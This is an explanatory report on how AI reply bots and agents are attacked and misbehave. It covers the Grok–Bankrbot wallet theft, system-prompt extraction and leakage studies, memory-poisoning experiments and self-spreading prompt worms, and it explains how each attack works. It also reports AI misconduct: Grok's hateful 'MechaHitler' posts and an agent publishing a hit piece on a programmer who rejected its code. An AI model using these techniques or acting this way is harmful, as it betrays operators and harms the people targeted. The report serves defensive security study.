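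In each case the bot does what its operator wants. Quoting is the easiest for a stranger to exploit, because the bot repeats the text unchanged. With a translation or a code, the stranger works backwards from the desired command to the text that will produce it. Summaries are less predictable, but a stranger can keep trying. If a request produces the right words only 5% of the time, fifty independent attempts have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

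The number of dangerous replies also depends on how freely bot B interprets them. The lamp program needs an exact phrase and ignores a post saying that green would be nice. Bankrbot accepts ordinary English, which is convenient for customers but lets far more of Grok's sentences count as orders. Grok's post of 7 March 2025, as ForkLog quotes it, only recommended a name and a ticker "for BankrBot deployment", and nobody had to disguise anything to get that advice.

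Bankr and Grok both described the 2026 theft as prompt injection. That is true of the whole chain, but perhaps not of Grok's part in it. If the attacker only asked for a translation, Grok did an ordinary job for a user, and the text first became an unwanted order when Bankrbot read it. In that case, only Bankrbot was a confused deputy. If the attacker's post told Grok to authorise a payment, both bots were manipulated. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the post was deleted. But even if Grok had resisted every injected instruction, it could still have decoded the message, so better resistance wouldn't have been enough to prevent the theft.

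### Which controls would have stopped it?

xAI could adopt some of the controls, and Bankr could adopt others. The table shows how each would apply to the theft and to the 2025 token launches.

| Control | Transfer of 4 May 2026 | Token launches of March 2025 | Does it depend on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok refuses to publish the reply | Only if Grok recognised the decoded text as a payment order | Unlikely, since suggesting a name is harmless | Yes |
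| xAI removes other bots' handles from Grok's replies | Probably stopped | Doubtful | No, though a filter that looks for commands does |
| Bankr ignores Grok's account | Stopped | Stopped | No |
| Bankr asks for confirmation through a separate login | Stopped | Stopped | No |
| Bankr pays only listed recipients | Stopped, if someone had set up a list | Not stopped, since a launch pays nobody | No |
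| Bankr limits spending to $500 | Stopped | Not stopped | No |

To refuse reliably, Grok would need to be told that its account has a wallet, that Bankrbot acts on its posts, and which sentences Bankrbot accepts as orders. xAI never set up the wallet, so it had little reason to tell Grok any of this. Grok would also have to recognize a payment order in every language and code it can read. Even that would not have helped in March 2025, when Grok was given nothing it had reason to refuse. Training a model to refuse the obvious cases is worthwhile and might work, but a cautious model would also turn away people who want a bank's message translated.

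xAI could instead check Grok's replies after the model has written them. CryptoSlate suggests decoding and classifying such text before publication, and removing strings that look like commands to a tool. A classifier is usually another model, which a new wording may fool. Deleting every other account's handle is a fixed rule that ordinary code can enforce, and it would have removed the tag from the Morse-code reply. It may not have been sufficient, because a bot can also notice a reply in a thread where somebody else has already mentioned it. Grok's suggestion of the name DRB, in the wording that ForkLog quotes, contains no handle at all. More fundamentally, xAI can't know which programs read Grok's posts. Any developer can write a new one without telling xAI, so the program that executes the commands has to decide whose words to trust.

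Bankr blocks commands from Grok's account with a single comparison in code, which works however cleverly a stranger writes. But the block covers only one account, and any other bot on X that translates or quotes for strangers creates the same opening. It also stops working if a programmer removes it. An automated test that imitates a command from Grok before each release would have caught the omission. Bankr could also refuse public commands from every account until its owner has logged in and allowed them. Under that rule, Grok couldn't have launched or sent a token, because xAI apparently never did either.

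A request for confirmation helps only if an attacker can't supply the answer. If Bankrbot had asked "Are you sure?" under Grok's reply, the attacker could have asked Grok another question whose natural answer is yes. The confirmation would have to go through a channel that strangers can't influence, such as Bankr's website, and show the exact amount and recipient. CryptoSlate similarly recommends that the assistant draft the transaction and a different part of the wallet approve it. Confirming trades elsewhere would take away much of Bankrbot's appeal, which is that people can trade without leaving a conversation on X.

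Recipient lists are equally strict and don't need the owner's attention for each payment. A list written by the owner would not have included the attacker's address, and the 24-hour delay for new entries gives an owner time to notice a change. But Bankr leaves the list off by default, so Grok's wallet would still not have had one. A list also works much better for someone who pays the same few addresses than for someone who wants to send tokens to new people.

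Spending limits protect neglected wallets because they are on from the start. The stolen tokens were worth about 349 times the $500 limit, so Bankr would have rejected the transfer without having to judge whether the request was genuine. Because the limit doesn't test whether requests are genuine, a thief could still take up to $500 a day until somebody noticed. When a limit is on, Bankr also rejects transactions in tokens it can't price, so an attacker can't use those tokens to avoid the limit. In a September security audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) counted the $500 limits among Bankr's safeguards but still warned that Bankr's agent can move funds and also reads material from outside.

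These limits would do little if a stranger could raise them. In 2025 someone sent Grok's wallet the tokens it needed to launch DRB, and in 2026 the attacker probably sent it the membership that widened its transfer rights. Anyone can send things to a public wallet address, so an item's presence in a wallet shows only that somebody put it there. Before Bankr changes what a wallet may do, it could require the owner to log in and accept the membership.

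## How do account bots give away their instructions and other private information?

A stranger could take money through Grok only because Bankrbot turned Grok's reply into a payment. Taking information is simpler because the reply itself can contain it. Anything in a bot's context can end up in its next public post, where the attacker can read it.

A bot can disclose its system prompt, as the remoteli.io bot did in 2022. It can disclose a secret in its context, such as a password, an access token or a visitor's phone number. It can also repeat part of a private conversation in public, for example by answering a post with details from someone else's direct message.

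### Why an instruction to keep a secret can fail

Suppose the museum's system prompt contains a discount code and the sentence "never reveal this code". The model receives both that sentence and a visitor's request as text, and it sometimes follows the request instead. A visitor can get the code without mentioning it, by asking for a translation or summary of the text that contains it.

The system prompt is at risk in every reply because it is always in the context. Other secrets are in the context because a developer put them there for convenience. The security organisation OWASP warns developers not to store database passwords or keys for other services in a system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) quotes OWASP's advice that the prompt "should not be considered a secret".

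Leaks from private to public places begin with the software that assembles the model's context. If it includes a direct message and a public thread together, the model has no reliable way to track who may read which sentence. Serpa and colleagues list two such cases. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel of the workplace messenger Slack made its AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels. In 2025, a developer asked an assistant to check the open issues, or problem reports, on a project hosted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One issue contained hostile instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private projects. Comet caused a similar leak when it took a login code from a user's mailbox and posted it on Reddit.

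A bot can leak private information without an attacker. An assistant that has read its owner's messages could mention a friend's illness in a public reply because it seemed relevant.

### What users learned about Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of the Grok chatbot noticed a new line in its system prompt, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read the prompt without any clever attack because xAI, which Musk owns, had left it open. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.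 Babuschkin said this showed the system working as it should, and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

In the second incident, people who mentioned Grok's account on X got replies about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. This lasted for several hours on 14 May 2025. One person had wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation, which came late the next day. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process but didn't name the person responsible.

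This time Grok's behaviour revealed the instruction, but the exact wording remained uncertain. Grok gave one user, the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, what it presented as the text of the change, but Platformer warned against trusting this because chatbots make things up.

xAI promised three things afterwards. Employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and the company would publish its system prompts on GitHub. xAI lists the collection there as covering both its chat assistant and the Grok bot on X.

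xAI has not kept its published record of Grok's prompts complete. It did post changes to Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 (Willison, 2025). The same month, it blamed a run of antisemitic replies partly on a line in the prompt, but that line appeared nowhere in the published history, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because updating by hand was "clearly not adequate".

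The updates later seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code projects, listed the last change as six months earlier. It marked the project inactive, although its general description still called the collection actively updated. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the collection. Grok 4.7 was available by October 2026, so the public is probably reading old instructions unless xAI has resumed its updates since May.

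Among the other large American developers, only Anthropic published its prompts at the time of that review. It has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, though Willison found that they left out Claude's tool descriptions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still praised Anthropic for publishing them.

### How easily do models give up their prompts?

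Researchers have known for years that persistence helps an attacker. The 2025 survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* cites an early experiment in which spreading an attack over several messages raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The models tested, such as GPT-4, are now obsolete.

Serpa and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and gave each a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code by messaging the model as an ordinary user. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, while the other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable. It also obtained codes from four models released during the study, bringing the total to 300. About nine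 in ten successful conversations contained only one message from the attacker, and more than half involved a language other than English.

The newest models from the leading companies did much better than the rest. The agent never got the code from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, or Grok 4.6 and 4.7, but it did from Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Once only the most resistant models remained, roughly 2,700 further conversations produced a single success. An operator who chooses a current top model therefore gets real protection against casual attempts. These results don't prove that the models are safe, because all the attacks came from one model and a stronger one might have done better. The code was also meaningless, and models may guard something they recognise as a password either more or less carefully than a meaningless code.

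A system prompt is harder to protect than a code, because an attacker can benefit from knowing roughly what it contains. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts each, and reported success with all of them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they counted an extraction as successful if a model described its instructions similarly when asked in different ways. Only Grok supplied the actual text. For 68% of the models, the agent recovered little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model might well recite without any secret prompt.

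Their controlled experiment is more informative. They wrote the system prompts themselves, so they could compare what the agent recovered with the original. The scores below measure similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. (A score of 0.5 does not mean that half the prompt leaked, since two texts on the same subject already resemble each other.)

| Model | No protection | Told not to reveal the prompt | Told in detail how extraction attacks work |
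|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

Simply telling the models not to reveal the prompt reduced the average score by only 6%, and Claude's score rose slightly. Describing the attacks in the prompt reduced the average by 18%. This is worth doing if the prompt must stay private, but it makes the prompt longer and still leaves much for an attacker to find.

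### Leaks without a disclosure

A model can also leak a secret while refusing every request for it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as lists of random numbers, and trained small models to guess the secret from the answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered a full four-digit secret 82% of the time, compared with a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it at random.

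They suggest that this happens because a model avoids the number it is protecting. If it must hide 47, then 47 turns up less often in its lists than it should, and someone who collects enough lists can notice the gap. This also explains why an operator who insists on secrecy can make the secret easier to find. With a brief instruction to keep the secret, the attack on Claude did no better than guessing, but with a long and emphatic one, it recovered 64% of the digits.

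The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the bot uses and how long the secret is, and if the operator has singled out the secret as confidential. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable when the secret was four digits long. Open-ended requests also revealed almost nothing, so a museum bot that only discusses dinosaurs and opening hours is a poor target, while a bot like Grok, which answers nearly any request from anyone, is a much better one.

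Personal assistants may leak facts about their owners in a similar way. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 stored memories about a user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained model could sometimes detect from the writing whether a particular memory had been in the context, even when the text never mentioned it. Detection was far from reliable, and the experiment covered only one user profile, but an assistant that posts publicly every day gives strangers a lot of text to analyze.

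### How can anyone tell a real prompt from an invented one?

When a chatbot prints its supposed instructions, it may be making them up. Experiments like Serpa and colleagues' avoid this problem because no model could guess a random 16-character code. With a company's bot, outsiders need other evidence that the instructions are real.

One way to check a bot's answer is to ask repeatedly and in different ways, because invented details should vary. In Zheng and colleagues' controlled tests, agreement between answers closely tracked accuracy. But a model can be consistently wrong. Of their 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the testing agent asked. They had probably learned the wrong name from other models' output during training.

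Comparing a recovered prompt with an independent copy provides much stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues' version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity with the one xAI had published. They also compared their results for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with prompts that others had recovered by taking the software apart, and one comparison scored 0.94.

Another difficulty is that a bot that can search the web may find somebody else's copy of a prompt and present it as its own. Willison couldn't rule this out with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. The bot first seemed to refuse to show its prompt, though this may have been a display fault. A user then got it to print a convincing prompt, but Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online.

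If a line in a supposed prompt explains something strange that the bot does, and the behaviour stops when the operator removes that line, the text is probably genuine. This check was unnecessary in February 2025 because Babuschkin confirmed the change.

### Keys and instructions on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook often have more private information to leak than a reply bot does. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched for text that looked like private information in nine days of the site's early posts and comments, written by about 27,000 agents. They found 572 matches for the patterns of API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of a key for Anthropic's models. Anyone who copies a working key can use the service at its owner's expense. They also found 6,128 references to system prompts, from 2,119 agents, including mentions of the file in which OpenClaw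 stores an agent's personality.

These figures probably overstate the leaks. Zhang and colleagues searched for patterns and did not check whether any key worked, so some may be placeholders or fakes. A mention of a system prompt may not be a disclosure either, because agents on Moltbook often discuss how they work. Their total of 25,376 "potential security issues" is an even worse measure of leaks, because it includes attempts to manipulate other agents and one account produced 8,118 of the matches. But a search for known patterns also misses anything an agent put in its own words, such as a remark about its owner's divorce.

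Even a few real keys would matter, because programs on Moltbook read new posts within seconds. Deleting a post may come too late, so the owner has to cancel the key.

### How much harm does a leaked prompt do?

A system prompt may show an attacker which requests the bot refuses, which exceptions it makes and which tools it can use. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in detail once someone establishes an educational purpose. An attacker who reads that rule in the prompt knows to claim an educational purpose. If the prompt explains how to issue a refund, the attacker also learns what a successful request looks like. A leak can also hurt the business, since competitors can copy a prompt that took months to write.

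But secrecy offers no protection against the many people who can get the prompt. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of leaked prompts from more than 30 AI products. They also cite an analysis of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT, which found 92.2% vulnerable to extraction. The thefts from Grok's wallet apparently didn't depend on knowing its prompt. The attackers needed to know how Bankrbot behaved, which anyone could see on X.

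Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to find out what a bot has been told to say. Both of Grok's 2025 incidents began with someone inside xAI, so defences against outsiders would not have prevented them. A single edit to a system prompt can change what a bot tells everyone who asks, even on subjects as sensitive as its owner's honesty. In February, users could quote the offending line within days, but in May they had to rely on a brief statement from the company. People who use a bot to settle political arguments have good reason to want to read its instructions.

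It is therefore sensible to write every system prompt as if it will be published. For example, a museum in a pay dispute might write "do not admit that staff are on strike", and if that leaked, it would do more damage than the strike. "Refer questions about the strike to the press office" would achieve much the same without embarrassing anyone. Publishing the prompt also lets the museum point to the real one if someone circulates a fake.

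This approach works only if the prompt contains nothing that must stay secret. The museum's discount code should be in the ticketing system, where ordinary software can check what a visitor types. The access token for the X account belongs in the software that sends the posts, where the model never sees it. Other people's bookings and messages should stay out of any context the bot uses to write public replies.

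An assistant that sorts its owner's mail has to read it, so it can't follow the last rule completely. The owner can still have the assistant use a separate session, without access to the mail, for public posts.

### Canary strings and output checks

Some private text will remain in the context, and operators can try to catch it before the bot posts it. One simple tool is a *canary string*, a random sequence of characters that the operator puts in the system prompt only for this purpose. Ordinary code searches every reply for the string. If it appears, the bot has almost certainly copied its prompt, and the code blocks the reply and alerts the operator.

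Searching replies for the canary code never flags an innocent reply and takes almost no resources, but it catches only exact copies. Serpa and colleagues note that their own test, which also searched for an exact code, missed partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks. A canary would probably have caught very little in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where 40 of the 41 models described their instructions without quoting them. It also can't detect when a bot reveals a visitor's phone number, because the number is elsewhere in the context.

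Operators can also search replies for text in the format of an API key or telephone number, or for the exact values of secrets they know about. Such a search would have stopped an agent from posting an intact key on Moltbook, but it fails when an attacker gets the model to disguise the secret. In their most realistic test, Fairoze and colleagues hid a nine-digit social security number among a personal assistant's files, then used prompt injection to make the assistant encode the digits in its punctuation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they got the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight in 29 of those, and the number never appeared in the output. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the whole number more often, but it also wrote the number in plain digits in 69 of 70 trials, which a simple filter would have caught.

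A second model can look for paraphrases that fixed patterns miss, though a stranger's wording may fool it too. Checking incoming messages has similar limits. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each message for signs of an extraction attempt. The classifier works well on crude, single requests but less well on an attacker who adapts over several messages. On a social network, the attacker could also spread those messages across several accounts.

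A reply bot can finish its whole answer and wait for checks before posting it. This is an advantage over private chatbots, which often display their answers word by word, so part of a secret may be on the screen before a check can stop it.

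## What happens when a bot learns from its own posts and from what it has read?

A bot's published replies can keep influencing it, because it may read them again. Suppose the museum's bot wrongly tells a visitor that the dinosaur hall is closed on Mondays. When someone asks another question later in the thread, the operator's software pastes the earlier replies into the context, including the mistake. A week later, somebody asks about Mondays elsewhere on X. The bot searches, finds its own reply or a post by someone who believed it, and takes that as confirmation. If the bot keeps notes between conversations, it may also have saved the Monday closure as a fact, so it can repeat the error without seeing the thread or searching.

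The model doesn't change in any of these cases. Old text returns to its context, so removing the text solves the problem if the operator can find every copy. Strangers can also use threads, search results and stored notes to influence a bot on purpose.

### Grok and the tone of the thread

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI was removing posts by that evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

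A few days later, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes the company saying the update added "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning old ones no longer intended for use. The update was active for 16 hours.

xAI looked for the responsible lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), identified three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already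 said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce users' existing leanings in a thread, including hate speech. The company said the instruction to follow the tone, in particular, made Grok put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. A hateful post could therefore steer Grok without an injected command, because the operator had already instructed Grok to match the tone. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, so the next person to summon it there would have given it an even worse conversation to match.

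Outsiders could hardly check these findings, which are the company's own, because its published prompts were incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different line in the published prompt, an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" that xAI had added over the 4 July weekend. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. But the historian Angus Johnston, cited by KnowTechie, gave examples in which Grok started the hateful content without provocation. Matching the tone of a thread can explain why bad threads got worse, but not Johnston's examples. Either line might explain those, since both instructed Grok not to fear giving offence.

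### A meme returns through search

On 15 July, xAI explained a separate fault in Grok 4, its newest model at the time. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The meme came from Grok's own posts a week earlier. Deleting those posts could not remove other people's screenshots and comments, so searches could still find the name.

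Grok 4 also searched when users asked what it thought. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company. Willison suspected this was unintended and came from a "weird sense of identity".

xAI responded by changing the prompt. The new lines told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. For questions about Grok itself, they said that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching there. As Willison noted, xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still request the search.

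This fix depends on the model following the prompt, and it covers only questions about Grok. Ordinary code could remove the bot's own posts from its search results, but it would miss many paraphrases and screenshots that other people post. The museum can solve the problem more easily for opening hours by having the bot look them up in the museum's calendar and never on X.

### A message on Discord redirects a payment on X

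*Memory poisoning* means planting text that an agent stores and later trusts. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, demonstrated it on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. The Princeton-led team connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and a wallet. At first, the agent sent 0.001 ETH when someone asked for it in a reply on X. The researchers stopped this by wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model to treat it as data.

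Next, they sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord containing an invented conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message in a database shared by all its channels. When another user requested a transfer on X, the software retrieved the false history and the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network, with worthless currency. Checking the X user's request for hostile text wouldn't have helped, because the request was ordinary.

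Patlan and colleagues then compared planted memories with injected instructions on a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks. Planted memories worked more often on every model. Injected instructions almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but planted memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases on the most advanced model tested. Those models are now obsolete. The researchers also inserted the false memories themselves, so they measured how readily a model acts on one without testing how easily a stranger could plant it.

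Stored text can also gain authority from where it appears in the context. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a user approved installing a hostile software package, text from the package could reach the assistant's memory and, through that, its system prompt. The text stayed there across projects and restarts. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt.

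### Biased comments without instructions

An OpenClaw agent's memory also goes into its system prompt, so a stranger's comment can end up among the operator's instructions. In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for the 2027 ACM Web Conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) used this to bias agents with comments that contained no instructions. They wrote 7,000 comments, worded as ordinary opinions, that each took a side on rival brands, celebrity rumours, policies or election candidates.

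The agent read these comments on a private copy of Moltbook, using an add-on the researchers had built to summarise social-media discussions. The add-on summarised everything but selected the planted comments for memory and stored them in a form the agent would consult later. The comments contained no commands and the add-on contained no opinions, so neither looked suspicious on its own.

The researchers then asked the agent for opinions and recommendations. Across six smaller models, an average of 97.9% of answers took the planted side, compared with 17.9% when the memory was clean. On GPT-5.5, the figures were 91.0% and 41.8%. When users expressed no view of their own, at least 93% of the emails the agent drafted for them in each test also leaned towards the planted opinion.

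This attack works only if the owner installs the add-on. When the researchers removed the add-on's selection and special storage, 3% to 22% of answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took the planted side. That is lower on average than with a clean memory, so the comments alone had no visible effect. But owners might well install such an add-on, because it passed all eight security scanners they tried and the automated audit of OpenClaw's official registry.

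Ordinary discussions can bias an agent too, though less strongly. In a separate test with 120 Reddit discussions, Seo and colleagues found that 45.0% of answers took a chosen side when the agent's memory was empty. The share rose to 55.0% when the agent had stored a summary of all the comments, and to 73.3% when it had stored only comments from that side.

A model's existing knowledge offers some protection. When the researchers planted support for 200 conspiracy claims about historical events, 28% of answers endorsed the claims. That rose to 63% when they replaced the famous names with invented ones. A planted comment about a matter of taste or a little-known local candidate is therefore likely to do more damage than one about a famous event.

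When an agent may rewrite its own instructions, it can be hard to tell where its behavior came from. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the agent's personality file, which included the line "Don't stand down" and invited the agent to update the file. The anonymous operator didn't know when that line had appeared or changed, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The programmer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, but couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had made the file combative. A log of every change to the file would have helped to settle this.

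### Why filters for commands miss planted opinions

Some memory poisoning is easy to spot. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant recommendations in AI assistants through links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. All of them used phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source", so a keyword search can find them. When Seo and colleagues added an explicit instruction to their 7,000 comments, a filter based on a language model flagged all of them, but without the instruction it flagged only seven.

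False statements are just as hard to filter. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 of them in an agent's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account. His company's screening software caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test but accepted all 360 false statements. A filter can't detect a wrong number of playlists unless it has the right one to compare it with. The false statements reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about its memory from 85% to 30%.

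Current models are also more likely to accept plain statements than commands. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested five commercial models with simple planted documents. The models saved something from 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents, but from 132 of 250 that stated a false detail plainly. A keyword filter did not change the results.

Seo and colleagues propose checking each memory for bias, rather than for commands, when the agent writes it. Their filter, which uses GPT-4.1, caught 82.1% of the planted records overall but only 63.0% of those about politics, its worst topic. It also wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 harmless records. Those were all neutral, so the test doesn't show how many honest opinions the filter would discard. Even at the measured rates, an agent that saved 990 neutral records and ten planted ones would lose about 55 neutral records and keep about two planted ones.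 The owner would still see the discarded comments in the day's summary, so wrongly discarding some might be tolerable.

### Labels, expiry dates and separate memories

An operator can also record where each memory came from and restrict what outside text may do. Motwani tested this on six models in a simulated office assistant, with 150 planted items per model. The table gives the share of items that later caused a wrong action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

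| Model | No defence | Model sees labels | Software enforces labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action until the user confirmed it. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. Even without an attack, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model. The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better, at least against models that are given only the labels.

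Labels work only if the agent keeps them when it takes notes. An agent may read a hostile web page, summarise it and save the summary as its own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and proposes tying a memory's authority to its original source.

Using labels only to rank memories is less effective. Karunanidhi's software scored each memory partly on its similarity to the question (weight 0.60) and partly on trust (weight 0.15). The user's own conversations had a trust value 0.7 higher than outside text, which added 0.105 to their score. A planted memory could cancel this by being 0.175 more similar to the question, and the planted memories gained 0.32 by copying the question's wording. Giving trust more weight raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%, but when the correct answers came from outside sources, the same setting reduced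 accuracy from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of outside text among the retrieved memories instead, though he hasn't tested this.

Expiry dates limit how long a planted memory stays usable, but they also delete useful facts. In Motwani's work, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, and the share of requests for which the agent lacked a needed detail rose by one to four percentage points. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual approach, in which trust in a memory declines with age until the agent stops using it. Neither approach helps if the agent acts on the planted memory the next day.

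Separate memories would have stopped the attack on ElizaOS, because text from Discord would never have reached a conversation on X. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart also prevents repeated questions. Agents often merge notes on the same topic, and in Motwani's test without this separation, the software labeled the user's own answers untrusted when it merged them with outside notes. The agents then asked for the same details again, and with Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were repeats.

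Source labels also make it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani deleted everything that came from the hostile documents, no planted items remained in the labelled memories. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items survived, because the agent's notes didn't record their source.

Rules that block payments don't stop a planted opinion from influencing a reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never acted on an untrusted memory when it could see the label, but it used one in 74 of 156 drafts when it had nothing better to use. A reply bot publishes its drafts, so its operator would have to treat every post as an action. The museum can avoid the problem by having its bot store nothing it reads on X. The bot then won't recognise regular visitors, but few people asking about opening hours will mind.

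## Can a hostile post spread from bot to bot?

The museum's bot stores nothing, which protects it from poisoned memories, but hostile text can also spread through what a bot publishes. Suppose a post asks every bot that reads it to reply with a lobster emoji and repeat the whole request. If the museum's bot complies, other bots that read the thread will see the request in its reply and can repeat it too. In *self-propagation*, text leads an agent to publish a version of the same text where other agents will read it. Security researchers call such text a worm, the same word they use for a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

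The lobster request needs no memory, because the bot repeats it straight away. To keep spreading after an agent starts a new session with an empty context, the text has to get into a file that the agent will read again.

### When does an outbreak grow?

Suppose each agent that reads a hostile post republishes it with probability p, and c other agents read each copy. Each copy then leads to cp new copies on average. The number of new copies grows from one round to the next if cp is above 1, or equivalently if c is above 1/p.

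If 5% of the agents that read a hostile post repeat it, the outbreak grows only if each affected agent has more than 20 readers. With 10 readers each, 100 affected agents cause about 50 new cases, then 25, and the outbreak ends with about 200 agents affected in total. With 40 readers each, the number of new cases doubles each round, so 100 become more than 100,000 after ten rounds. Even with 40 readers each, an outbreak that begins with a single agent has about a one in five chance of dying out.

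Only agents count towards c, so a museum whose 50,000 followers are all human can't spread anything this way. Immune agents also slow an outbreak. If a share v of the readers never comply, each case causes cp(1 − v) new ones, so with 40 readers the outbreak stops growing once half of them are immune.

The difficult number is p. Experiments have produced values from zero to more than 90%.

### From Morris II to AgentWorm

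An early demonstration was Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024 to target AI email assistants and named after an internet worm of 1988. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Morris II established that self-replicating prompts can spread through applications built on language models. The poisoned email entered the store of messages that an assistant consults when it writes, and its text then got into new emails. But Morris II never took lasting control of an assistant, and it stopped spreading once the software no longer retrieved the poisoned text.

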